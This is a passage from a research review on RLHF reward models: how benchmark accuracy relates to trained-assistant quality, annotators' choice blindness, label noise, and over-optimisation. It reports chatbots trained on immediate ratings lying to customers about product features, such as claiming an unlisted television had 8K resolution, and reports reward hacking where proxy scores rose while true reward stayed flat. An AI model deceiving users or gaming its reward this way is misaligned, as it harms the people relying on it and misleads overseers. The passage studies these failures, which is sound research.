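| Everyday requests | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Each sample has only 120 to 376 comparisons, so the mathematics figure of 87.5% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Arena's model also had an advantage because it learned from this site's voters. The mathematics score is probably high because people agree more readily when one answer is right, which raises the maximum accuracy a model can reach.

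The Skywork model looks much better on RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark that measures something different from Arena's votes. It scores 78.4% there at picking the best of four answers, compared with 25% for guessing. On everyday requests, it matched Arena's voters 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Benchmarks without choices

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built their benchmark from 1,865 requests, most of them from real conversations. In most of its categories, the "better" answer is not one that somebody preferred:

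| Category | What makes an answer "better" |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Two language models independently judge it accurate |
| Precise instructions | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | It agrees with the most common solution, which a person then checks |
| Safety | It follows written rules on when to refuse |
| Focus | It answers the actual request, while its rivals answer altered versions |
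| Ties | It is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow |

The best reward model in the original tests scored 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Malik and colleagues avoided preference labels because preferences are subjective. That is a sensible way to test for errors, but a high score doesn't show that a reward model predicts what people choose. If the benchmark included the business plan and a fact-checker went through the costs, B would be the better answer, and a reward model that agreed with the 80 people who picked A would get the item wrong.

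It doesn't show that the model measures benefit either. Accurate answers often help people more than inaccurate ones, but nobody checked whether these answers helped the people who received them.

Preference Proxy Evaluations tests reward models separately on human votes and on correctness. In the correctness tests, programs check answers to questions in mathematics, science, coding and other subjects. The best reward model preferred the right answer to a wrong one 69% of the time on average. Frick and colleagues assumed that experts would always prefer correct answers. But they found that accuracy on votes better predicted which trained assistants users would like, because "correctness and human preference do not necessarily align".

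### Whether accuracy predicts a better assistant

Developers care about a reward model's accuracy mainly as a sign of how an assistant trained with it will turn out. In an early test, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by flipping different shares of their training labels. They treated each model as the truth and optimised a language model against the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm for RLHF. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results.

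Frick and colleagues used real votes instead. They had each of nine reward models pick out better and worse replies to 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of the same language model on each set of picks. Arena's users then cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. The benchmark's scores correlated at 0.77 with the voting results, though with only nine reward models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. Four of the nine trained models did slightly worse than the model they were copied from, but the differences were within the margin of error.

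Malik and colleagues found a stronger link for best-of-N sampling. When they used 113 reward models to pick from 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. The link was much weaker in PPO training with 17 reward models. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good assistants, while some high-scoring ones produced poor assistants, mostly because their training had started from a different version of the underlying model than the assistant's. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce a better assistant. Training with a small reward model tended to raise scores by making replies longer.

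In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared six reward models, treating the scores of a separate one as the true reward. They gave one of the six perfect accuracy by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The other five ranked the assistant's own replies correctly 59% to 66% of the time. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward correlated at −0.28 with accuracy on those replies and at 0.83 with reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores across the replies an assistant is likely to write. The negative correlation depends heavily on the model with compressed scores, which they built to test their theory.

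Later results don't depend on a specially built model. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 existing reward models. Every version of accuracy they tried had a correlation below 0.4 with the improvement, and some correlations were negative. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out reasons before giving a verdict, and found correlations of 0.22 to 0.38. On one of its benchmarks, though, the reward models all scored between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation hard to find. On that same benchmark, a score that also included the quality of the reasons had a correlation of 0.95.

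| Work | Reward models | Measure of success | Correlation with accuracy or benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Scores from another reward model | 0.75 for best-of-N, 0.61 for PPO |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Users' votes | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-N, 17 for PPO | Test questions | 0.87 for best-of-N, weak for PPO |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Scores from another reward model | −0.28 |
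| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Scores from another reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Other researchers have tried to build better predictors. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its tests of individual users' preferences track the results of best-of-N and PPO more closely than other benchmarks do. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces pairwise comparisons with a test of whether a reward model's internal representations distinguish qualities such as correctness and verbosity. It reports that performance on this test correlates strongly with the results of PPO. Both claims come from the people who made the benchmarks.

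In all of this work, researchers measured success by higher scores from another reward model, more correct answers or more votes. None of them measured whether users were better off. The result with real votes shows that agreement with some people's choices helps predict other people's choices.

### Why equally accurate reward models train differently

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model always works best for it. RLHF also uses the gaps between scores. Suppose an assistant writes replies A and B equally often, and two reward models both rank B higher, one by 1 point and the other by 0.01. Each training step shifts the assistant towards B in proportion to the gap, so at first the assistant learns 100 times more slowly from the second model.

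Multiplying every score by 100 would fix this if all the gaps were small, but a reward model may separate gibberish from sensible replies by a wide margin and hardly separate the sensible ones. An assistant that never writes gibberish then has little to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1/variance^(1/3), and so without limit as the variance approaches zero. The variance depends on which replies the assistant tends to write, and in their experiments, which of four public reward models worked best depended on the language model being trained.

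Slow learning can protect users when a reward model ranks responses wrongly. If it scores flattery above a better response, a small gap between the two scores does less damage than a large one because the model being trained learns to flatter more slowly.

It also matters which pairs a reward model gets wrong. Suppose there are 100 possible replies, which form 4,950 pairs. A reward model that puts the worst reply at the top but ranks the other 99 correctly gets 99 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 98%. When it chooses among replies drawn at random, it selects the worst one whenever that reply is drawn, which happens 15% of the time with 16 draws and 47% of the time with 64. Another reward model could also reach 98% by making 99 mistakes among the weakest replies, but it would almost always select the best reply drawn.

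Some errors even help. Suppose an assistant answers the business question with something warm but vague 60% of the time, something poor 39% of the time, and something warm and honest 1% of the time. The true rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1, so the average is 0.31. In a simple version of the learning rule that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push towards each kind of reply is

probability × (reward − average reward)

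This gives 0.114 for the vague reply and 0.007 for the honest one, so training mostly makes the assistant vaguer. If a reward model wrongly gave vague replies 0, the average would fall to 0.01, and training would slightly discourage vague replies and encourage the honest reply most. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around a mediocre reply for an arbitrarily long time. They also trained a model to follow two rules at once. When one rule was much easier, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both.

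A reward model can also rank a pair of replies correctly by such a narrow margin that a typing error in the request would reverse the ranking. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests how far the predicted probability of the right choice falls after small changes to requests or replies.

### Annotators who don't notice a swap

High accuracy in predicting people's choices means little if those choices depend on incidental details of how and when people are asked. Wu borrowed an experiment from psychology to test how well annotators keep track of their own choices. In the original experiment, researchers asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and often gave confident reasons for choices they hadn't made.

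Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, participants saw the reply they had chosen and were asked to explain the choice in writing. Four times per person, they saw the other reply instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none.

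One participant chose an answer explaining how Venus, the "morning star", came to be linked with the devil. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The written reason drew on the swapped reply in only 42 of the 200 cases. It matched the reply the person had really chosen in 69 cases and was too vague to classify in 71. Many people therefore seem to have remembered something of their choice without noticing the swap, or without bothering to report it. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who described them only afterwards.

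The experiment is small, and the four swaps given to each person aren't independent, so the published margin of error (86% to 94%) is probably too narrow. Participants also saw only one reply when they gave their reasons, while professional annotators can often see both. Two language models classified which written reasons counted as noticing a swap, though the task was simple and their classifications always matched.

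A more basic limit is that failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the original pick was arbitrary. Measuring how often people would change their picks would require asking them again, which Wu leaves for later work. Participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which by the earlier calculation puts the ceiling for these pairs between 56% and 67%. The 56.1% figure doesn't separate disagreement between people from cases where people would change their own picks.

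Replacing annotators with language models doesn't remove the problem. Wu asked 15 models to compare replies, then calmly told each model it had chosen the reply it rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had given its choice without reasons. Social pressure had a larger effect. When Wu described the choice correctly but said the other reply was much better, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

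### Training on flipped labels

Wu flipped some of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, but not in the test pairs, to see how unreliable labels affect a reward model. In the smaller of two model types, with 86 million parameters, flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of labels reduced accuracy by 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 points. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, accuracy fell by 17.4 points to chance. The average score gap between chosen and rejected replies shrank much sooner. Flipping about 16% of labels halved the gap for the smaller model, and flipping about 33% halved it for the larger one, which had 2 billion parameters.

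Most of this pattern follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. If 80% of people pick A and a developer flips a share s of the labels at random, the share labelled A becomes 0.8 − 0.6s:

| Labels flipped | Share labelled A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

With unlimited data, A's reward stays higher until half the labels are wrong, so accuracy on clean test pairs wouldn't change before then. But the reward gap shrinks as soon as some labels are wrong, and RLHF depends on the size of that gap. In the earlier example with a penalty weight of one quarter, label noise that reduced the gap to 0.49 would mean RLHF raised flattery to only 44% of replies, instead of 97%.

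Wu also tested how flipped labels affect best-of-N sampling. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, the reward models trained on flipped labels selected the replies they scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored those selections. The benefit of choosing among 64 replies shrank as more labels were flipped, and it disappeared at 50%. The corrupted reward models' own scores for the selected replies kept rising with N, even at 50%. This would happen with random scores too, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of four.

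Wu argues that standard accuracy misses this damage. That is fair for moderate corruption, since few developers would worry about losing 0.9 points of accuracy. But the benefit vanished only at 50% corruption, where accuracy had also fallen to chance. The reference reward model was trained on the original labels, so it inherits their errors. The test therefore shows how far the picks moved away from that model's scores, and lower scores needn't mean that people would like the replies less or benefit less from them. Both model types are also small by current standards, and Wu didn't test full RLHF training.

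Test pairs usually come from the same annotators as training pairs. If 30% of the test labels were flipped too, a measured accuracy of 63% would drop to about 55%. The developer would see the low accuracy but couldn't tell whether the reward model or the labels caused it.

Real mistakes aren't random either. In Wu's experiment, flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage than flipping those with the largest gaps. Annotators are probably least reliable on pairs with small gaps. If smooth prose misleads most people in the same direction, as in the business-plan example, the training and test labels will contain the same mistake, and accuracy will stay high.

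### How the question changes the answer

Developers can also shift people's choices by changing what they show or ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues ran three experiments in which people compared short stretches of behaviour. The researchers showed some people numbers they wouldn't normally see, such as the total reward in each stretch, trained others to judge by a particular rule, and reworded the question in the third experiment. All three changes significantly affected the preferences people reported, although the researchers weren't trying to change what people wanted.

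The aim was to make people's answers fit the model of choice that a learning program relies on. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by much of the same team, had found that the usual model fits poorly. Under that model, people compare stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. Suppose a delivery van is 10 streets from its destination and loses 1 point for each street it drives. In one clip it drives three streets closer, and in another three streets away. The van loses 3 points in both clips, so the usual model predicts that people will split evenly between them, but most people would surely prefer the first.

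Knox and colleagues instead score each clip by how far it falls short of the best possible driving:

shortfall = best total from the start − (reward during the clip + best total from the end)

The best total from the start is −10. In the first clip the van ends 7 streets away, so the shortfall is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0. In the second it ends 13 streets away, so the shortfall is −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6. Knox and colleagues call this shortfall "regret". Their regret-based model predicted people's choices in a simple driving game better than the usual model did, and the rewards they inferred with it led to better driving. The model assumes that people know what the best driving would be. That assumption fails in Marklund and Van Roy's example, where a person wrongly thinks a grid wraps around.

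These experiments used simple games, so they don't show how large the effects would be with chat replies, but the same difficulty could easily arise there. The owner of the business plan may well pick reply A if a developer asks which is more pleasant to read, but may pick B if asked which shows better judgement about the business. Even if a reward model predicted both answers accurately, the developer would still have to decide which question to train on.

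### What perfect prediction would leave out

Suppose a reward model had enough information about each of the 100 people to predict every pick, including which 20 would choose B. Its accuracy would be 100% whether all 80 people who picked A later lost their savings or none did, because neither the training data nor the test includes anything that happens after the pick.

Asking the same people again after they spend ten minutes with the cost table would show whether their picks were stable. But if they misjudge the market in the same way every time, their picks would be perfectly stable and predictable and would still lead them to open a business that fails.

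## Simulations in which the person's true benefit is known

Researchers can't look up how much reply B would benefit the owner of the weak business plan, so they simulate people and set each person's goals as numbers before the experiment starts. They can then calculate how much benefit a choice, a rating or a reward model misses.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated people walking to lunch in a small town with doughnut shops, a noodle shop and a vegetarian café. Some of these people were prone to temptation. They followed a rule called hyperbolic discounting, which shrinks the appeal of anything that isn't immediate:

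appeal now = utility / (1 + k × delay)

A larger k means more impatience. Suppose that k is 1, doughnuts are worth 6 points to Alice and the café is worth 10. When she sets out, the doughnuts are 3 steps away and the café is 5 steps away, so their appeals are 6/4 = 1.5 and 10/6 = 1.7, and she heads for the café. Her route passes the doughnut shop, and at its door the doughnuts have an appeal of 6 while the café, two steps further on, has an appeal of 10/3 = 3.3, so she goes in. Beth has the same goals and the same impatience, but she foresees that she would be tempted and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

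Evans and colleagues wrote a program that inferred people's goals from the routes they took. It considered many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, and calculated how probable each one was. When someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once, it calculated only a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. That probability rises if the researchers assume at the start that random errors are rarer. A program that made no allowance for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café lunch to random error.

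A false belief could also explain Beth's detour. She may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. The program kept both explanations, since one walk isn't enough evidence to tell which is right.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain the two routes. The judges knew that the walkers had accurate information, and had seen each walker choose the café before. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. This suggests that the program's assumptions are close to the ones people use every day, but it doesn't prove them right. The program treats the utilities without the discount as Alice's real preferences, so it gives priority to what she wanted when she set out over what she wanted at the shop door. Bernheim and Rangel argued that choices alone can't settle that kind of conflict.

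### Learning the mistakes from data

A developer who doesn't know which mistakes people make might hope to learn them from behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using 12 kinds of simulated people who moved around grids where seven squares were worth points. Some planned perfectly, some gave in to temptation like Alice or planned around it like Beth, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The other six kinds were versions of these that also made random errors.

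A program watched the moves and inferred the points. Shah and colleagues then calculated how much of the achievable true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred points. They also tested how well the program predicted people's moves after the walls had changed position. The figures below are averages over the 12 kinds of people:

| How the program treats people | Achievable reward recovered | Moves predicted |
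|---|---|---|
| As perfect planners | 67.0% | 59% |
| As noisily rational | 79.7% | 59% |
| Learns their mistakes from tasks with known goals | 89.5% | 60% |
| Learns mistakes and goals together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 61% |
| Learns mistakes and goals together from scratch | 2.6% | 69% |

Several moves are often equally good, so no method could predict every move. But the program that predicted moves best recovered almost none of the reward. It would rank first under the choice standard and last under the welfare standard.

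Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the moves alone aren't enough to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Starting from a perfect planner adds the missing assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

A wrong assumption about people could be as harmful as making no assumption. When people planned well but made random errors, the program that treated them as perfect planners recovered only 8.5% of the reward, because it interpreted every error as evidence of what they wanted. Treating people as noisily rational was safer, and recovered at least about 70% of the reward for each of the 12 kinds of people.

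Learning the mistakes has its own drawbacks. The program used a neural network to imitate planning, and the imitation was imprecise. When the simulated people planned perfectly, an exact formula for planning recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the learned version. To reach the 89.5% in the table, the program also needed 7,000 examples in which it was given the person's goals before it could infer the goals in another 1,000. No developer has comparable data for real users. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers will need some middle ground, in which programs learn from data but also use what psychologists already know about human biases.

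### How rational, and choosing from what?

Programs that model people as noisily rational need a value for β, which represents how consistent people's choices are. Suppose someone picks an option that is 1 point worse, by their true goals, than the best one available. If the program sets β to 1, the probability that someone with those goals would pick it is at most e⁻¹, or 37%. If it sets β to 10, the limit is e⁻¹⁰, less than 0.005%, so a single mistake can lead the program to rule out the person's true goals.

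Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulations, where overestimating people's rationality did much more harm than underestimating it. They also simulated systematic mistakes, and tried estimating β from tasks where the program was given the goal. This helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared mainly about the most intense moments, but not with people who overrated their chances of a good outcome. The owner of the business plan is probably in the last group. Even where the estimate helped, a program given the exact bias often did far better. In a small study with seven real people, estimating β improved the inferred goals when participants had to steer through a slippery grid themselves. It made little difference when they compared routes, which they did almost without error.

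A program can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan's *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging draws their attention, without noticing a cheaper packet beside it that holds more. A program that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

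Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot on grids with patches of lava. They compared the reward it earned after inferring a person's goals from the wrong list of options with what it would have earned using the right list. Many errors in the list made no difference to what the robot did, and some helped. If the person would pick the same route from either list, the harm from listing too few options and the benefit from listing too many cancel out on average.

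The worst results came when the robot's list included the best route, which the person couldn't take, and omitted some routes the person could take. The average loss was 2.06 points and the largest was 24.7, while reaching the goal was worth only 2. Suppose a person can take only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list contains that route alongside shorter and safer ones, the person seems to have picked the worst option on purpose. The robot then infers that people enjoy lava and long walks, when they actually dislike both.

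Suppose a user sees two replies side by side and picks reply A without reading far enough to see the costs discussed in reply B. The user hasn't really considered B, though a developer might think the options are obvious because both replies were on the screen. A reward model will still treat the choice as evidence against replies that discuss costs.

### Over-optimisation curves

A researcher can use an existing reward model in place of a person, instead of writing the person's goals by hand. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their "gold" model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the proxies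 and measured how the gold score changed.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found formulas for the gold score in terms of d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the replies have moved from the starting model:

best-of-N sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

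Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they reverse (this β is unrelated to rationality). For best-of-N sampling, d² is log N − (N − 1)/N. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, which takes about 150 draws. By d = 4, or about 24 million draws, the whole gain would be gone.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

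They suggest two causes for the gap. If a proxy's score is the gold score plus random noise, selecting high scores partly selects for luck. With equal amounts of true variation and noise, only half of any gain in the proxy score would be real. But under simple assumptions about the noise, the gold score would still keep rising, so luck can't explain why it falls. They suggest that the fall comes from replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. A proxy might learn that longer replies are better because that was true of its examples, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

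Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods follow the same formula, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes research in which true reward could rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the replies that optimisation favours. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model's proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training on legal reasoning, while its true reward stayed near zero and its answers grew until they hit the length limit.

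Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each further round helps less. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that a proxy trained only on an expert model's numerical scores failed within 200 training steps in every round, even though the researchers kept updating it. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments held up better.

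More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. They haven't yet tested this with human preferences.

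The gold model in these experiments is itself a model of preferences. If it had been trained on the choices of people like the 100 in the business-plan example, an assistant that flattered every user would score very highly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Their curves measure how far optimisation can move an assistant away from one standard based on choices, and any gap between that standard and welfare would be additional.

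### Shoppers who find out what they bought

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built simulations in which a person's benefit depends on what they do after talking to an assistant. A customer consults a chatbot about three products, three restaurants or three online courses. Each option has a price and eight other features, such as a television's resolution, and the listing may leave a feature unspecified. The chatbot can see the listings, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one absolute requirement and often wants the cheapest option that meets it.

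Liang and colleagues scored the outcome with a simple rule:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the customer buys something that doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid

In one case the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had it, and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't give a resolution. Buying C scores 1,438/1,438 = 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77. Buying B scores −1 if an unlisted feature counts as missing.

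The chatbots were two small language models from Meta, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. A larger Llama model played the customer and judged the service. For each task, it made 11,000 comparisons between two shops' chatbots. It judged them either as soon as the conversation ended (immediate feedback) or after choosing what to buy and finding out whether the purchase met the requirement (hindsight feedback).

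With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. In the shopping task, Llama 2 trained with PPO ended with an average rating of about 4.9 out of 5 and an average utility of −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, at −1 each, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. In the television case, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback with DPO told the customer that option B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

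With hindsight feedback, average utility was +0.18 and the average rating was about 3.8. In the television case, the chatbot correctly recommended option C. In the restaurant and course tasks with Llama 3, immediate feedback again raised immediate satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility substantially.

The effects also carried over to other tests. Llama 3 answered fewer questions truthfully after training on immediate feedback from the shopping task, and more after training on hindsight feedback. On a set of tests for made-up information, its average accuracy was 44% before training, 43% after immediate feedback and 50% after hindsight feedback.

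### The human experiment

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use their two DPO-trained Llama 3 chatbots. Each participant received one of ten shopping scenarios and one of the chatbots. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and they saw replies that the chatbot had written in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the item.

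| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference between the first two ratings, 0.05, is well within the margin of error of about 0.28. A company that asked customers for a rating at the end of the chat would have found the two chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings also had no significant correlation with utility, so the company couldn't have used them to tell which of that chatbot's customers had done well.

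This is stronger evidence than the simulation alone, because real people did the rating and were misled. But they were shopping to meet an assigned requirement, had no money of their own at stake, and learned the outcome within minutes. People who had spent $1,010 might have asked more questions. With only ten scenarios, the results could also depend on the particular products.

Liang and colleagues also checked the simulated customer against people. In ten further scenarios, 30 people each compared two shops, and the simulated customer agreed with the majority every time. That is encouraging, but a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in 20 tries.

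### Why separate outcomes remove the incentive to mislead

A customer who rates a chatbot before knowing how the purchase will turn out has to guess, and the chatbot's answer influences that guess. Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer leaves with a utility of 0. A dishonest one says that option B has it, and the customer is 90% sure this is true. The customer expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. If ratings follow expectations, the dishonest chatbot gets better immediate feedback.

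With hindsight feedback, Liang and colleagues generate the outcome in a separate simulation that has no access to the conversation. The lie can still persuade the customer to buy option B, but it can't change option B's resolution in the simulation. The purchase turns out to be unsuitable, the utility is −1, and the lie now scores lower than the truth.

This works even if the simulation makes some mistakes. Suppose it wrongly shows option B as having 8K resolution 20% of the time. Selling B then scores 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 on average, still worse than 0. When Liang and colleagues used a weaker simulator, the chatbot's own small model, the average utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18.

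The simulated outcome can be inaccurate even when it doesn't depend on what the chatbot says. If the simulation were wrong about option B 60% of the time, selling B would earn +0.2 on average, and training would reward the chatbot for persuading people to buy it. The chatbot couldn't cause these errors, but it could learn to exploit them, much as other assistants exploit errors in a reward model.

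The feedback also covers only what the customer finds out. In a case that Liang and colleagues report as a failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) both had them, but the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback told the customer that only A did. The customer bought A, which was suitable, and never learned about B. The utility was 770/950 = 0.81, and the feedback did not penalise the omission. Liang and colleagues also tried revealing all the facts about every option, which would expose such an omission.

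Real consequences can take much longer to appear than a television's resolution. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback comes as close as one likes to a judgement of the whole future if the simulation runs long enough. With N steps of hindsight, the difference in reward that it misses is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. If each step is a week and γ is 0.99, a year of simulated outcomes can still miss up to 59% of the largest possible difference between two replies. For the business plan, a simulation that stopped after the first year could show a cheerful owner with a new shop, and leave out the bankruptcy in the second.

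### Who writes the utility

Liang and colleagues chose the score of −1 for an unsuitable purchase. If customers could return a television free of charge, a fair score for buying the wrong one might be close to 0, and if it were exactly 0, no chatbot could have a negative average. Their rule also never scores a suitable purchase below buying nothing, however high the price, so a customer who spent the rent money on a suitable 8K television would score higher than one who bought nothing.

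The rule also relies on one particular theory of welfare, a version of preference satisfaction in which people are better off when they get the feature they asked for at a low price. Someone who can't see any difference between 4K and 8K would lose nothing in experienced utility by buying the wrong set, and option B would score much higher under a theory based on feelings.

These choices are easy to defend for televisions, because nearly everyone agrees that a shop assistant shouldn't lie about the resolution. The simulations are good evidence that ratings can reward such lies, and that showing people the outcome can prevent this. A developer can't learn from them how often this happens with real users, because the researchers also decided how much the customer knows, which mistakes the customer makes and how much a lie harms the customer.

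A researcher simulating the owner who promised to reopen the family shop would have to decide how many points the promise is worth, and that number would determine whether flattery helped or harmed the owner in the simulation.

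## Surveys that ask people to judge their own choices

Researchers who don't want to decide how many points a promise is worth can ask people to judge their own choices. Usually they record what someone chooses, then separately ask which option that person expects to make them happier, or which they would want more of. If the answers often differ from the choices, a reward model trained on the choices is learning something that people don't fully endorse.

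### Choosing one option and expecting to be happier with another

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put hypothetical decisions to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One of the 13 scenarios offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 with time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with time for only 6. People said which job they thought they would choose, and which they thought would give them a happier life.

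The two answers matched 83% of the time on average. So even a reward model that predicted every choice correctly would have disagreed with people's own forecasts of their happiness in about one case in six. The mismatches also leaned heavily in one direction. These are the students' answers, leaving out those who expected no difference in happiness:

| Decision | Chose the first, expected to be happier with the second | The reverse |
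|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 2% | 3% |
| More pay or more sleep | 23% | 1% |
| A selective college or a more sociable one | 22% | 3% |
| A practical career or a passion | 35% | 3% |

Careless answers alone probably wouldn't produce such lopsided figures. The researchers included the choice of fruit as a check on their method, because little besides enjoyment depends on it. Mismatches were more common in the decisions that students had described as important in their own lives. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting happiness.

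The students also rated each option on 11 other goals. Expected happiness predicted their choices far better than any other goal. But at a given level of expected happiness, students were more likely to choose an option that offered a greater sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status. Expected happiness explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other goals raised this to 41%. For the decision between a career and a passion, adding them raised the figure from 24% to 37%.

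When asked directly, only 7% of the students said that any mismatches in their answers were mistakes, and 23% expected to regret them. Many explained that they were weighing their own happiness against that of family or friends, or against long-term success. In a small follow-up, students compared being born in 1950 with being born in 1990. More students chose 1990 but expected to be happier in 1950 than chose 1950 but expected to be happier in 1990. Those students don't seem to have misunderstood their own interests.

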